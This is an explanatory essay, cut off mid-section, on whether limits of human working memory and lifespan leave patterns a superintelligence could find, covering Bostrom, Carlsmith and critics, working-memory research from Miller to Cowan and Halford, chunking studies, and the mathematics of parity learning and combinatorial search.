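# Human working memory and lifespan as reasons a superintelligence could find patterns people miss

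## The argument and its premises

A superintelligence is a system, usually an imagined artificial one, that far outperforms people across most kinds of intellectual work. Writers who think such a system is possible often point to hardware, since electronic signals travel faster than nerve impulses and a data centre can be expanded, while the skull limits the size of a brain. Another argument starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once and have only a few decades to learn and work. If important discoveries lie beyond those limits, a machine without the limits could make them, perhaps using few resources, and gain a good deal of power by doing so.

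Working memory is the small set of items a person can keep active and relate to one another while thinking. With practice, people group related items into a chunk, which takes up only one place in working memory. A fluent reader, for example, holds a five-letter word as one item, where a child holds five separate letters. The patterns in this argument are regularities in data, texts or mathematics that allow prediction, proof or control. Examples include Kepler's laws of planetary motion and the twitch that reveals a card player's bluff.

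The argument runs as follows:

1. People have small working memories and short lives.
2. Finding some patterns takes more working memory, or more time, than a person has.
3. External aids (writing, notation, computers and other people) do not fully make up the difference.
4. A mind without these limits would find many such patterns cheaply.
5. Finding them would give that mind large practical advantages.

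The conclusion is that effective superintelligence is possible, meaning a system that far exceeds people in what it can discover and bring about, whether or not it has thoughts no person could ever follow. The argument therefore doesn't need to settle whether such thoughts are possible, a dispute that has taken up much of the discussion. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, DragonGod held that people are universal learners, able to grasp anything given enough time and resources, and doubted that a machine could be to people what people are to chimpanzees. Several commenters left that question open but denied that it mattered in practice. One imagined a medieval lord facing a technologist who is making gunpowder. The lord could presumably have learned the chemistry, but he has no idea what is happening when he sees it. Another agreed with DragonGod that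 the gap would be one of degree but still thought the comparison with lower animals was a fair guide to "effective cognitive power".

Accepting premise 2, that at least one pattern lies beyond unaided human reach, commits a reader to almost nothing about premise 4, which requires that many such patterns can be found with few resources. Premise 4 also contains a claim about machines that does not follow from any fact about people, because removing a limit on memory does not supply the ability to use the extra capacity. The phrase "large practical advantages" is weaker than the decisive advantage over everyone else that some writers have in mind, so a reader can accept all five premises without expecting one machine to dominate the world.

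### Who states which part

The argument has no known originator. Its parts appear separately across two decades of writing about machine intelligence, and most of the writers who supplied them were arguing for something else.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) gives an early list of five machine advantages. Machines can pass signals about four million times faster than nerve fibres do. They can quickly carry out long chains of steps, whereas the brain cannot rapidly perform a computation of more than about a hundred steps in sequence. They can grow to the size of buildings or cities. Their designers can build them to form beliefs and pursue goals more rationally. They can also inspect and edit their own workings. Neither working memory nor lifespan has its own entry, though Muehlhauser mentions the method of loci, which is memorising things by placing them along an imagined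 route, as a modest human version of self-editing. He called the list partial. It supports premise 4 but has little bearing on the first three, since the speed of nerve fibres is not evidence of which discoveries people have missed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His list of ten advantages, available in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, covers both limits. In the entry on storage, he puts human working memory at four or five chunks and suggests that a machine with more might intuitively grasp relationships that "humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation". He warns, however, that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips would be misleading. In the entry on reliability, he notes that brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay permanently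 after a few decades. The two limits appear in separate entries, and Bostrom does not combine them in the list into a claim about undiscovered patterns.

Bostrom makes part of that claim when he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, follows Bostrom in defining a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The study notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* reproduce Bostrom's example of a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Such a mind would no longer be limited by a human lifespan, but it could still hold only four or five chunks in working memory at once.

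A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that break into parts. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, summarise the idea of a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom thought that such a mind might solve some problems that would defeat a loosely organised collective of any size. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, so nobody could solve them piecemeal. This is the closest his book comes to premises 2 and 3 combined, and it is openly speculative. He suggested some kinds of scientific breakthrough and strategic thinking as candidates, and wondered whether philosophy advances so slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it, but he admitted that we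 cannot clearly see what all these problems are. That difficulty is unavoidable, because nobody can give an example beforehand of a pattern that is beyond people.

Bostrom also distinguished what a system can do as it stands from what it could do after building something better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, calls these direct and indirect reach. It explains that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. This helps the argument from human limits, since a machine that had escaped only one of the two limits might use its advantage to get past the other.

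Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives a reason to expect that extra hardware would broaden a mind's thinking as well as speed it up. By Amdahl's law, if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a program's work, the program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. With nine tenths of the work shared, a thousand processors yield a speedup of only about ten, because the remaining tenth still has to run in sequence. The surplus processors can instead be used to tackle a larger problem. For a mind, Sotala suggested, that could mean "something like a greater working memory equivalent", with more trains of thought under way and more considerations weighed in each decision. A later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016), argues that larger working memories might allow much more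 detailed mental simulations.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the plainest statement of premise 3, the claim that aids fall short, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He writes that human thinking depends centrally on the brain "even in groups, and with the assistance of technology", and that the brain has very specific constraints. It has about a hundred billion neurons, each firing at most some hundreds of times a second, runs on about 20 watts, and has to fit in a skull. He also lists limits on memory capacity and on how fast information gets in and out. Carlsmith grants that the powerful actors in history have been groups with tools rather than lone thinkers. Companies outdo individuals, especially on work that people can do in parallel, but he thinks human abilities still hold them back. He adds that machines could form groups and build tools too. The fair comparison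 is therefore between people with aids and machines with aids, so even if a notebook makes up for the limits of human memory, it does not by itself close the gap.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, an opponent of Bostrom's, offers one explanation of why groups fall short. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), he pointed out that machines exchange gigabits per second and people exchange bits, while the human brain, by the best estimates he knew, computed faster than machines did. People can therefore work out far more than they can tell one another. Similarly, the economist Noah Smith proposed in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026 that there may be "cloud laws", regularities that technology could exploit but that are too diffuse for any individual to intuit or communicate. His main example is language. Decades of research produced no simple laws of how people convey meaning,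 and then language models learned to do it without anyone finding such laws. If other subjects are like that, adding more people will not help much, because each person has to explain what they have noticed in a way that someone else can follow.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes a suggestive calculation about lifespan. If the best balance of computing power and training data for AI systems also held for brains, a brain would ideally learn from roughly 10,000 times more data than a lifetime supplies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a version of premise 5, as they expect AI systems doing research to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. But their argument for this rests mainly on how fast the quantity of AI labour is growing, and it would still hold if limited memory had never made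 people miss anything.

### Two senses of low-hanging fruit

Scientists call a discovery low-hanging fruit when it is easy to make, without specifying for whom. The argument depends on the premise that a discovery that is hard for people could be easy for a superintelligence.

A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* described how the easy experiments ran out in one small field, the study of graphene, which is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In their first paper on it, Konstantin Novoselov and Andre Geim made some, laid it on a base, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. That work led to a Nobel Prize, and apart from the insight behind it, many laboratories could have done it. Some years later, the clearest route to a publishable result was to make a huge flawless sheet, lay boron nitride on top, put a second sheet above that without letting the two touch,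 attach wires at exact spots, and then destroy the base underneath, all while keeping every surface clean. The commenter had published one of the easy experiments and could not do another that simple in the same area.

The low-hanging fruit in this story was within reach of any competent person who looked. Its disappearance is not evidence about discoveries that are easy only for a larger mind, which could remain even in the most thoroughly studied fields. Another commenter in the same discussion said he had no idea whether superintelligences would run into a similar shortage, and that seems the right attitude on this evidence. People can also make the opposite mistake, when a machine finds an easy result that specialists had overlooked, of concluding that human memory was the obstacle. Such a result shows that nobody was looking, and perhaps that machine labour is cheap.

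To tell the two kinds of discovery apart, we have to look at how much work the search takes, for a person and for the machine. Whether people can understand a discovery once they have it does not separate the two kinds, because a proof can be short and easy to check and still take an enormous search to find.

### Why a pattern goes unfound

Suppose a man has had headaches for years and does not know why. He could have missed the explanation in at least four ways.

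- *Neglect.* The headaches come on Saturdays, when he skips his morning coffee. A glance at a calendar would show it, and he has never glanced.
- *Time.* Several relatives had the same complaint, and one of them hit on the cause. The answer is somewhere in a roomful of family letters that would take him years to read.
- *Too many parts.* The headaches come only when a short night, a missed meal, red wine and a change in the weather fall together. Any two or three of these do him no harm, so each suspect looks innocent when he considers it alone.
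- *Missing data or instruments.* His boiler leaks carbon monoxide, which he can neither see nor smell, and he owns no detector.

Only the patterns people miss because they take too long to appear or have too many parts support the argument directly, since a longer life or a larger working memory would have made the difference. An ordinary person could find a neglected pattern by looking for it. A large workforce of machines could find many neglected patterns, and might become very powerful that way, but this would be a case for cheap labour. In the boiler example, a better thinker might suspect the boiler sooner from the headache diary, or get more out of the existing readings, but someone would still have to buy a detector to measure the gas. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, makes the general point that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce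 new facts".

The argument needs both limits in its first premise because external aids often get around the memory limit by taking more time. With a notebook, for example, the man could check his suspects in every combination, but he would need time to do it. DragonGod claims that people can grasp anything "given enough time", but a human lifespan is too short for that. A later commenter on the same side of that debate accepts that a machine might finish in reasonable time what would take human mathematicians centuries.

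In real cases, the reason for a pattern is seldom given. One commenter on the reading-group guide reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others blamed the loss of easy problems, bureaucracy, or a failure to recognise recent achievements. One of them observed that each explanation broadly fits the facts. The draft post *Draft/WIP* proposes that working memory, or something related to it, is a major bottleneck on intellectual progress. This would also lead us to expect a slowdown in science, but so would several other explanations.

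### Which premises critics reject

Few people dispute that humans have small working memories and short lives, but more people doubt that these limits hide important patterns. Davidmanheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, accepts that some patterns are beyond human intuition, since anyone can make a puzzle nobody can solve, but asks whether the domains that matter have solutions that people cannot intuit.

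Premise 3 faces the most direct objections. DragonGod thinks people can use pen and paper or a laptop to grasp concepts too large for working memory. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring machine intelligence, agrees that machines will have unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but in remarks that Smith quotes, he says people can already get most of this from external tools. Chollet also objects to premise 4. He regards intelligence as how efficiently a mind converts information into skill, and he believes this efficiency has an upper bound that clever people are already fairly near.

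The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, object to premises 4 and 5. They think there are few real tasks in which human limitations matter as much as they do in chess. In other tasks, they expect a high irreducible error, meaning the error that remains however good the predictor is, because the available data do not determine the outcome. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained human forecasters at predicting elections. Lawrence has a related view, which Sotala quotes, that uncertainty grows so quickly as one looks ahead that more computation is no use past some horizon. This is one of the better reasons to doubt premise 5, though Lawrence also gives one of the better reasons to believe premise 3.

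Even writers who worry about superintelligence have reservations about the claim that greater intelligence brings power. A common argument for this claim is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on people, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, and the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees.

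## How much a person can hold in mind at once

The argument starts from the premise that people have small working memories. The best-known estimate, seven items, comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the printed version of a lecture comparing two kinds of experiment. Later researchers have mostly argued for a smaller number, and some doubt that there is a fixed number.

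### Miller's two limits

Experiments on absolute judgment test how well people identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. A researcher named Pollack played people one tone at a time, and they answered with the number assigned to it. When the set contained only two or three tones, listeners never confused the tones. With five or more they often did, and with fourteen they made many mistakes.

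Miller measured such results in bits. One bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives, so choosing among *N* of them takes log₂ *N* bits. Identifying one of fourteen tones, for example, takes 3.8 bits. Pollack's listeners conveyed at most about 2.5 bits in their answers, however many tones he used, and that is enough to tell about six tones apart. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. Miller's average over all the studies he could find was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. Spreading the tones over a wider range helped little, and someone who could tell apart five high tones in one session and five low tones in another could not tell apart all ten together. This limit matters little for discovery, because a scientist who needs to distinguish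 twenty levels of saltiness can use an instrument.

The other kind of experiment tests the span of immediate memory. Someone reads out a list, and the listener tries to repeat it. Most people manage about seven decimal digits. Miller at first supposed that both limits of seven had the same cause, so that memory, too, would hold a fixed amount of information. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so people should have remembered only two or three such words. When the psychologist Hayes tested this, they remembered about five. Binary digits carry one bit each, so people should have remembered about 23 of them, but they remembered about nine.

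The amount of information people remembered varied more than fivefold between binary digits and words, while the number of items varied less than twofold. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of items, which he called chunks, while absolute judgment is limited by the number of bits. He suspected that the recurring seven was just "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

### Four places, or none

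Seven is probably too high an estimate of working memory, because people taking a span test can silently repeat part of the list while attending to the rest. Someone who recalls eight digits may be reciting five and holding only three in mind. People can also group neighbouring digits. The psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected experiments that prevent both. In some, researchers flash up a large array of items, or play a spoken list to people who are attending to something else, which leaves no time for rehearsal. In others, people keep repeating a single word while they take in the list.

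Cowan also looked for sudden drops in performance. For example, people count up to about four objects quickly and accurately, but become slower or less accurate with more. There are also indirect signs. When people name all the fruits they can think of, for instance, they produce them in bursts of about five or fewer.

The results clustered around four chunks, with averages between three and five and individuals ranging from two to six. Cowan's later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, again put the limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Some of the neatest evidence comes from experiments that teach people to associate certain words in pairs. When people then keep repeating "the" while studying a list, they remember about three units, whether those units are single words or learned pairs.

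A weakness in Cowan's case is that he had to choose which experiments to count. He included only those in which people should have been unable to group the items, and he acknowledged that few of the researchers had checked this directly. He excluded tasks in which people must keep updating what they hold in mind, which can be difficult even with three items. His main reason for trusting his choices was that such different experiments gave similar answers.

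Researchers still disagree about how much a person can hold in mind at once. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing Cowan's four-unit model with a rival seven-unit model. In one of the tasks behind the higher figure, average capacity stayed the same when the researchers varied the viewing time. This is evidence against the explanation that the higher figure came from giving people longer to look at the material. Another possible explanation is that some of the seven units go to the mental procedures a task requires, leaving fewer for the items themselves.

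Some psychologists reject the idea of fixed places, or slots, and regard working memory as a resource that a person can divide among any number of items, remembering each one less precisely as the number grows. In a typical experiment, people glimpse several coloured squares and then try to pick out the exact colour of one of them on a colour wheel. Their errors grow with each added square, starting with the second, whereas a mind with four simple slots should do equally well up to the fourth. Defenders of slots reply that two or more slots can hold copies of the same square when there are only a few squares, and that people start to guess once there are more than about three or four. Working memory is limited under either theory, because a fifth item either pushes out one of the others or makes all of them vaguer.

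### Relating things to one another

Remembering four facts is different from working out how they relate to one another, which is what discovery usually depends on. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring human capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process, instead of by the number of items.

Relations seem to matter even in remembering a simple list. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they nearly always confused the right word with another from the same list. They still knew which words were on the list but had lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer concluded that the limit applies to the temporary links between words and their places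 in the list, which he calls bindings, and not to the words themselves.

The most direct test of how many things people can relate at once is *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005). Each problem gave participants a bar chart of invented findings on an everyday topic and an incomplete written description, which they had to complete to match the chart. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data.

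One of the topics was cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because how much freshness matters depends on the flavour. If the difference between flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. If that in turn depends on whether the cake is low in fat, the interaction is four-way. The interaction order is the number of variables someone must consider together to see the pattern. Nobody can find a four-way interaction by studying the variables two at a time and adding up the results.

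With two options for each variable, the chart for a two-way interaction has four bars, and each further variable doubles the number. People might therefore do worse on interactions with more variables simply because they have more to read. To rule this out, the researchers compared a three-way problem, which has eight bars, with a pair of two-way problems, which have eight bars in total. They compared a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems in the same way, and kept the amount of text about equal.

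Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence also fell as the number of interacting variables rose, according to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release about the study. Some participants said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

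Graeme Halford, who led the research, explained in the release that a four-way interaction requires people to think about relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars. The sixteen bars make eight pairs, each with a difference between fresh and frozen. Comparing these differences across flavours gives four results, comparing those across icing gives two, and the last comparison gives one. That makes fifteen subtractions, which anyone could do on paper. The experiment therefore measures how much people can grasp at once, which is much less than they can calculate step by step.

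The man whose headaches required four triggers on the same day had to detect a four-way interaction. That was the most the participants could manage, and unlike him, they knew which variables mattered and had a chart of them.

This was one experiment with 30 people and one kind of task, and the participants were probably better at it than most people would be. Halford also said in the release that we would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. That goes well beyond his results, and mathematicians prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by using algebra instead of mental pictures. He was more persuasive about tasks with too many variables. A worker may give up, he said, or may slip into a simplified version of the task that ignores some of the variables, and make the wrong decision. A scientist who did the same might find a real pattern in two or three variables and have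 no sign that a fourth was missing.

### How chunking works

People can think about things that have more than four parts, largely by chunking. Cowan gives the example of the letters FBICBSIBMIRS. Someone who knows the American institutions can divide the letters into FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, while someone who doesn't has to remember twelve separate letters. The letters in each name are already linked in long-term memory, the lasting store of what a person has learned, so working memory has to hold only the four names, and the person can recall the letters from those.

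People can also invent a code that lets them remember more. Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith that used strings of binary digits such as 101000100111001110. Few people can repeat these eighteen digits after hearing them once. There are only eight possible groups of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, and someone who has learned to call them 0 to 7 can remember the string as 504716. Smith taught such codes to twenty people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, though by less than he had expected, apparently because people who are still translating one group miss part of the next. After drilling himself until the translation was nearly automatic, Smith could repeat about forty binary digits without error.

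Chess players do something similar without setting out to. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot devised a test in which players look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it from memory. Masters get almost every piece right, while novices manage three or four. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave this test to three players, ranging from a novice to a master, and also had them copy a position that was in plain view. They used the players' glances at the board, and their pauses when working from memory, to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. The master remembered familiar arrangements of several pieces, while the novice remembered single pieces. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, all three players did badly. The usual estimate is that a master has about 50,000 of these arrangements in long-term memory.

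Sala and Gobet (2016) later qualified the result for random positions. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, they pooled studies from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage even when the material is random. This fits the theory, because a few familiar groups will turn up by chance. It was harder to explain why the chess master often recalled more chunks than working memory should have been able to hold, as Chase and Ericsson (1982) point out in *Skill and Working Memory*.

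*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes how a student known as S.F. raised his digit span from 7 to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second. If he repeated a list correctly, the next was one digit longer; if he failed, it was one digit shorter. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth he suddenly got past ten digits.

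S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times. 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned groups that could not be times into ages or dates, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. Before he had thought of using ages, the experimenters checked his account by giving him lists that he could not turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20 per cent. When they gave him lists made up entirely of possible running times, it rose by more than 25 per cent.

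S.F. needed more than this code to reach 79 digits. Another trainee, who turned digits into dates and times of day, got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, because she tried to hold all the groups in working memory. S.F. had also memorised an outline in which to file his groups. He put three or four digits in nearly every group, combined a few groups into a larger one, and later combined the larger ones as well. He recalled the list by working through the outline. Nearly all the digits were in his long-term memory. When the experimenters interrupted him in the middle of a list, he had only the last few seconds of it in mind. Chess masters may well file positions in a similar way.

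*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* claims in its summary that, given the right system, "there is seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". But Chase and Ericsson put the reliable capacity of short-term memory at three or four units, however much a person practises. S.F., who had practised recalling digits, showed no change in his span for letters, and the groups of digits he turned into times, ages or dates almost always had three or four digits. Chase and Ericsson do say that working memory grows with skill, but they count anything in long-term memory that an expert can retrieve quickly as part of it. On that definition, experts have large working memories in their own fields, and the first premise would need to be restricted.

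However, a person who can retrieve many items can't necessarily consider them together. In one test, the experimenters gave S.F. a group of digits from a list he had just memorised and asked for the group before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds when both groups were in the same part of his outline of the list and 10.1 seconds when they were not. He could recite the whole list, but he had to search for the connection between two neighbouring parts of it.

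### What cannot be chunked

Chunking puts more into each place in working memory but does not add places. It also hides detail. For example, someone who thinks of speed as one quantity needs one place for it instead of two for distance and time, but has to unpack the chunk to ask what would happen if only the time changed.

A more serious restriction is that people can use a chunk only if they already know the structure. Cowan reasons that to join items for the first time, a person must have all of them in mind at once, so a new chunk should contain no more than about four. That chunk can then become part of a larger one, and he sees no limit to how far this can go. A person may therefore be able to learn a pattern with twenty parts if three or four of them make sense alone, by learning those first and building on them. A pure five-way interaction has no smaller pattern to learn first, because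 nothing shows until all five variables are considered together.

Existing chunks also affect what people notice. In an experiment described by Chase and Ericsson, Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones but have different aims. They then showed people the same position twice, once as go and once as gomoku, with the board turned and the colours swapped so that nobody would recognise it. When people thought the position came from go, they remembered nearly twice as many of the stones that mattered in go as when they thought it came from gomoku. The reverse was true for the stones that mattered in gomoku. Expertise of this kind makes it easier to see patterns already known in a field, and may make it harder to see others.

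### What sets the limit

Psychologists disagree about why the limit is so low. Cowan attributes it to the focus of attention, because he thinks people can deliberately recall or report only what they are attending to. Oberauer attributes it to temporary links that interfere with memory once there are too many to keep apart. A third idea is that items fade unless the mind keeps returning to them, so capacity is the amount a person can cycle through in a short, fixed time. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, note that this idea had gone more than forty years without a conclusive test. If it is right, thinking faster would increase capacity unless items also faded faster, as they would in Bostrom's sped-up copy of a brain. Some researchers have also suggested that a small working memory helps people learn, in which case the limit would not be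 purely a defect.

People differ in working memory capacity, and those with more tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve unfamiliar problems. *The Impact of Symmetry* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.47 between working memory and reasoning, after correcting for measurement error. This means the two share about 22 per cent of their variation (0.47 squared). The studies with the strongest results found that they share no more than half.

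People with more working memory tend to be better at finding patterns, but it is unclear whether the extra capacity is the cause. Carpenter and colleagues used Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes, to argue that it is. *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands* explains that they found high scorers could keep track of more rules and goals at once, which plausibly depends on working memory. But high scorers were also better at spotting abstract relations, which doesn't necessarily depend on it. Healthy adults can hold only about two to six chunks in mind at once, so comparing them gives little idea of what a mind that held fifty could do.

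## Patterns that need many things considered together

Experiments can measure how many variables people can relate at once, but not what people miss because of this limit. Mathematics can partly fill that gap, because a mathematician can invent a pattern and calculate exactly how much of it someone would see by looking at only some of its parts.

### A pattern with no visible parts

An electrician can wire a stairwell light to three switches, one on each floor, so that flipping any switch changes the light. The light is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a parity.

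Suppose a tenant who doesn't know the rule records the light and the position of the ground-floor switch. When that switch is up, the other two can be both up, both down, or one up and one down in either order. The total number of switches up is then three, one, two or two, so the light is on in two of the four cases. It is also on in two of the four cases when the ground-floor switch is down. Recording the first-floor switch as well doesn't help, because whatever the positions of those two, the light is on with the third switch in one position and off with it in the other.

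The same reasoning works for any number of switches *k*. Once *k* − 1 of them are set, the last one decides whether the light is on, so if that switch is up half the time, the light is on half the time. The light can therefore be predicted perfectly from all *k* switches, but no better than by a coin toss from any smaller set. Someone who could relate only four variables, about the limit for Halford's participants, would find no pattern in a parity of five.

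A parity stays completely hidden only if the switches are independent and each is up half the time. If each of four switches is up 70 per cent of the time, the light is on 53 per cent of the time when a given switch is down and 47 per cent when it is up. The tenant could detect this difference, but would need about a thousand observations to distinguish it from chance. Each additional switch reduces the difference to 40 per cent of its previous size.

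Many patterns with several parts leave much larger traces. Suppose the man whose headaches need four triggers on the same day encounters each trigger on half of all days, independently of the others. A diary would show that he never has a headache without red wine, one of the four, and that he has one on an eighth of the days when he drinks it. On those days, he gets a headache only if he also missed a meal, and a quarter of the days with both triggers end in a headache. He can find the whole rule this way, one trigger at a time, without comparing all sixteen combinations. A small working memory makes it hardest to find patterns like the stairwell light, where knowing part of the answer doesn't help predict the outcome.

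### The cost of searching

If a pattern shows only when someone looks at the right set of variables together, the obvious way to find it is to try every set. With 100 variables, the number of possible sets rises steeply with the size of the set. The times below assume that a person checks one set a minute for 2,000 hours a year, and that a computer checks a million sets a second without stopping.

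| Variables in the set | Sets among 100 variables | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 2 weeks | under 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 161,700 | 16 months | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 33 years | 4 seconds |
| 8 | about 186 billion | 1.6 million years | 2 days |
| 12 | about 1,050 trillion | 9 billion years | 33 years |

A person can easily check one set of four with a pencil, but checking every set would take most of a working life, so memory and lifespan together limit what a person can find.

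The computer works sixty million times faster than the person, which lets it check every set of twelve variables in 33 years instead of every set of four. A mind with enough working memory to take in twelve variables at a glance would still have more than a thousand trillion sets to check, unless it had some way to narrow the search.

Searching many sets also produces false alarms. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. Testing every set of four among 100 unrelated variables by that standard would yield about 196,000 false discoveries. If the data also contained one real pattern, it would be mixed in with them.

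Fresh data can remove the false alarms. A second batch of observations, tested at the same level, would leave about 9,800 of the 196,000, and a third would leave about 490. After six batches, the expected number of false alarms is below one, and the real pattern will remain if it is strong enough to pass every test. For sets of eight, nine batches are enough. The amount of data needed to remove false alarms therefore grows much more slowly than the work of searching.

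The amount of data needed can also grow very quickly. With *k* yes-or-no variables there are 2^*k* possible cases, and if the pattern can take any form, what happens in one case gives no information about the others. The man with headaches has 16 kinds of day to observe. With 20 possible triggers he would have 1,048,576, and seeing one new kind each day would take him almost 2,900 years. With 33 yes-or-no traits, there are more possible combinations than people alive, so no study of human beings could observe them all. A mind of any size would face the same shortage of data, and could overcome it only by correctly assuming that the pattern has some simple form.

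### What a larger memory buys

A parity has a simple form, and a learner who knows that the rule is a parity can avoid the search. Each observation of the switches and the light gives an equation, and the learner can combine the equations to eliminate the unknowns one by one, as in school algebra. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), *n* + 1 random observations of *n* switches will very probably be enough. With 100 switches, about 101 observations would identify the right set of switches out of 2^100 possible sets.

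This method requires the learner to store the equations, which take up about *n*² bits. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with under *n*²/25 bits of memory needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with *n*. Such a learner can still try the possible rules one after another, but this quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows. The theorem applies to a learner that sees a stream of observations and can return to one only if it has stored it. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* reports that the same bound holds when the rule involves only a few of the switches.

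Raz used the result to design a cipher. Two people share a secret set of positions in a string of *n* bits. For each bit of their message, they take a new random public string and disguise the bit with the parity of the string's bits in the secret positions. An eavesdropper who knew enough past strings and their parities could work out the secret by algebra. But an eavesdropper with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory has almost no chance of doing so, unless the two people use the cipher an exponential number of times.

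This is probably the clearest proof that a learner with too little memory can miss a pattern despite seeing plenty of data. It supports the argument about superintelligence less strongly, because the task requires little memory. For 100 switches, the equations fill a hundred lines of a notebook, with a hundred digits on each. Nobody could hold them all in working memory, but a patient person could write them down and do the algebra.

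A learner can also make up for a small memory with more data or more time. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (Garg, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which a small part of the data hides a structure. For example, in a survey of *m* people with *n* yes-or-no questions, nearly everyone might answer at random, while a fraction *k*/*n* of them all answer yes to the same *k* questions. Up to a constant factor, a program that reads through the answers *p* times needs at least *n*³/(*m p k*⁴ log *n*) bits of memory to detect that such a group exists. More people or more readings lower this bound. Once *m* reaches about *n*³/*k*⁴, the program needs only a running count of the yeses, because the group raises the total enough to notice.

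Algebra fails to recover a parity if even a small share of the observations are wrong, because combining equations also combines their errors. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports a widely held conjecture that learning a parity from such data is hard even at very low error rates. If the parity involves only *k* of the *n* variables, a learner can do somewhat better than trying every set of *k* variables. The best method known takes time proportional to *n*^(*ck*) for some *c* below 1, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). But *k* is still in the exponent, so each variable added to the parity multiplies the work. Neural networks also learn large parities poorly.

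Premise 4 of the argument is that a mind without human limits would easily find many patterns that people have missed. If the conjecture is right, noisy parities with many variables are an exception, because people cannot see them and a machine would also find them hard to detect. The most promising patterns for a machine would have too many parts for a person to hold in mind but would still give enough partial evidence to guide the search.

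### How common high-order patterns are

Factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once in planned combinations, provide some evidence on this. Engineers and scientists use them to separate main effects, the effects of single factors averaged over the others, from interactions between two or more factors. They call an effect active if it is large enough to stand out from the noise.

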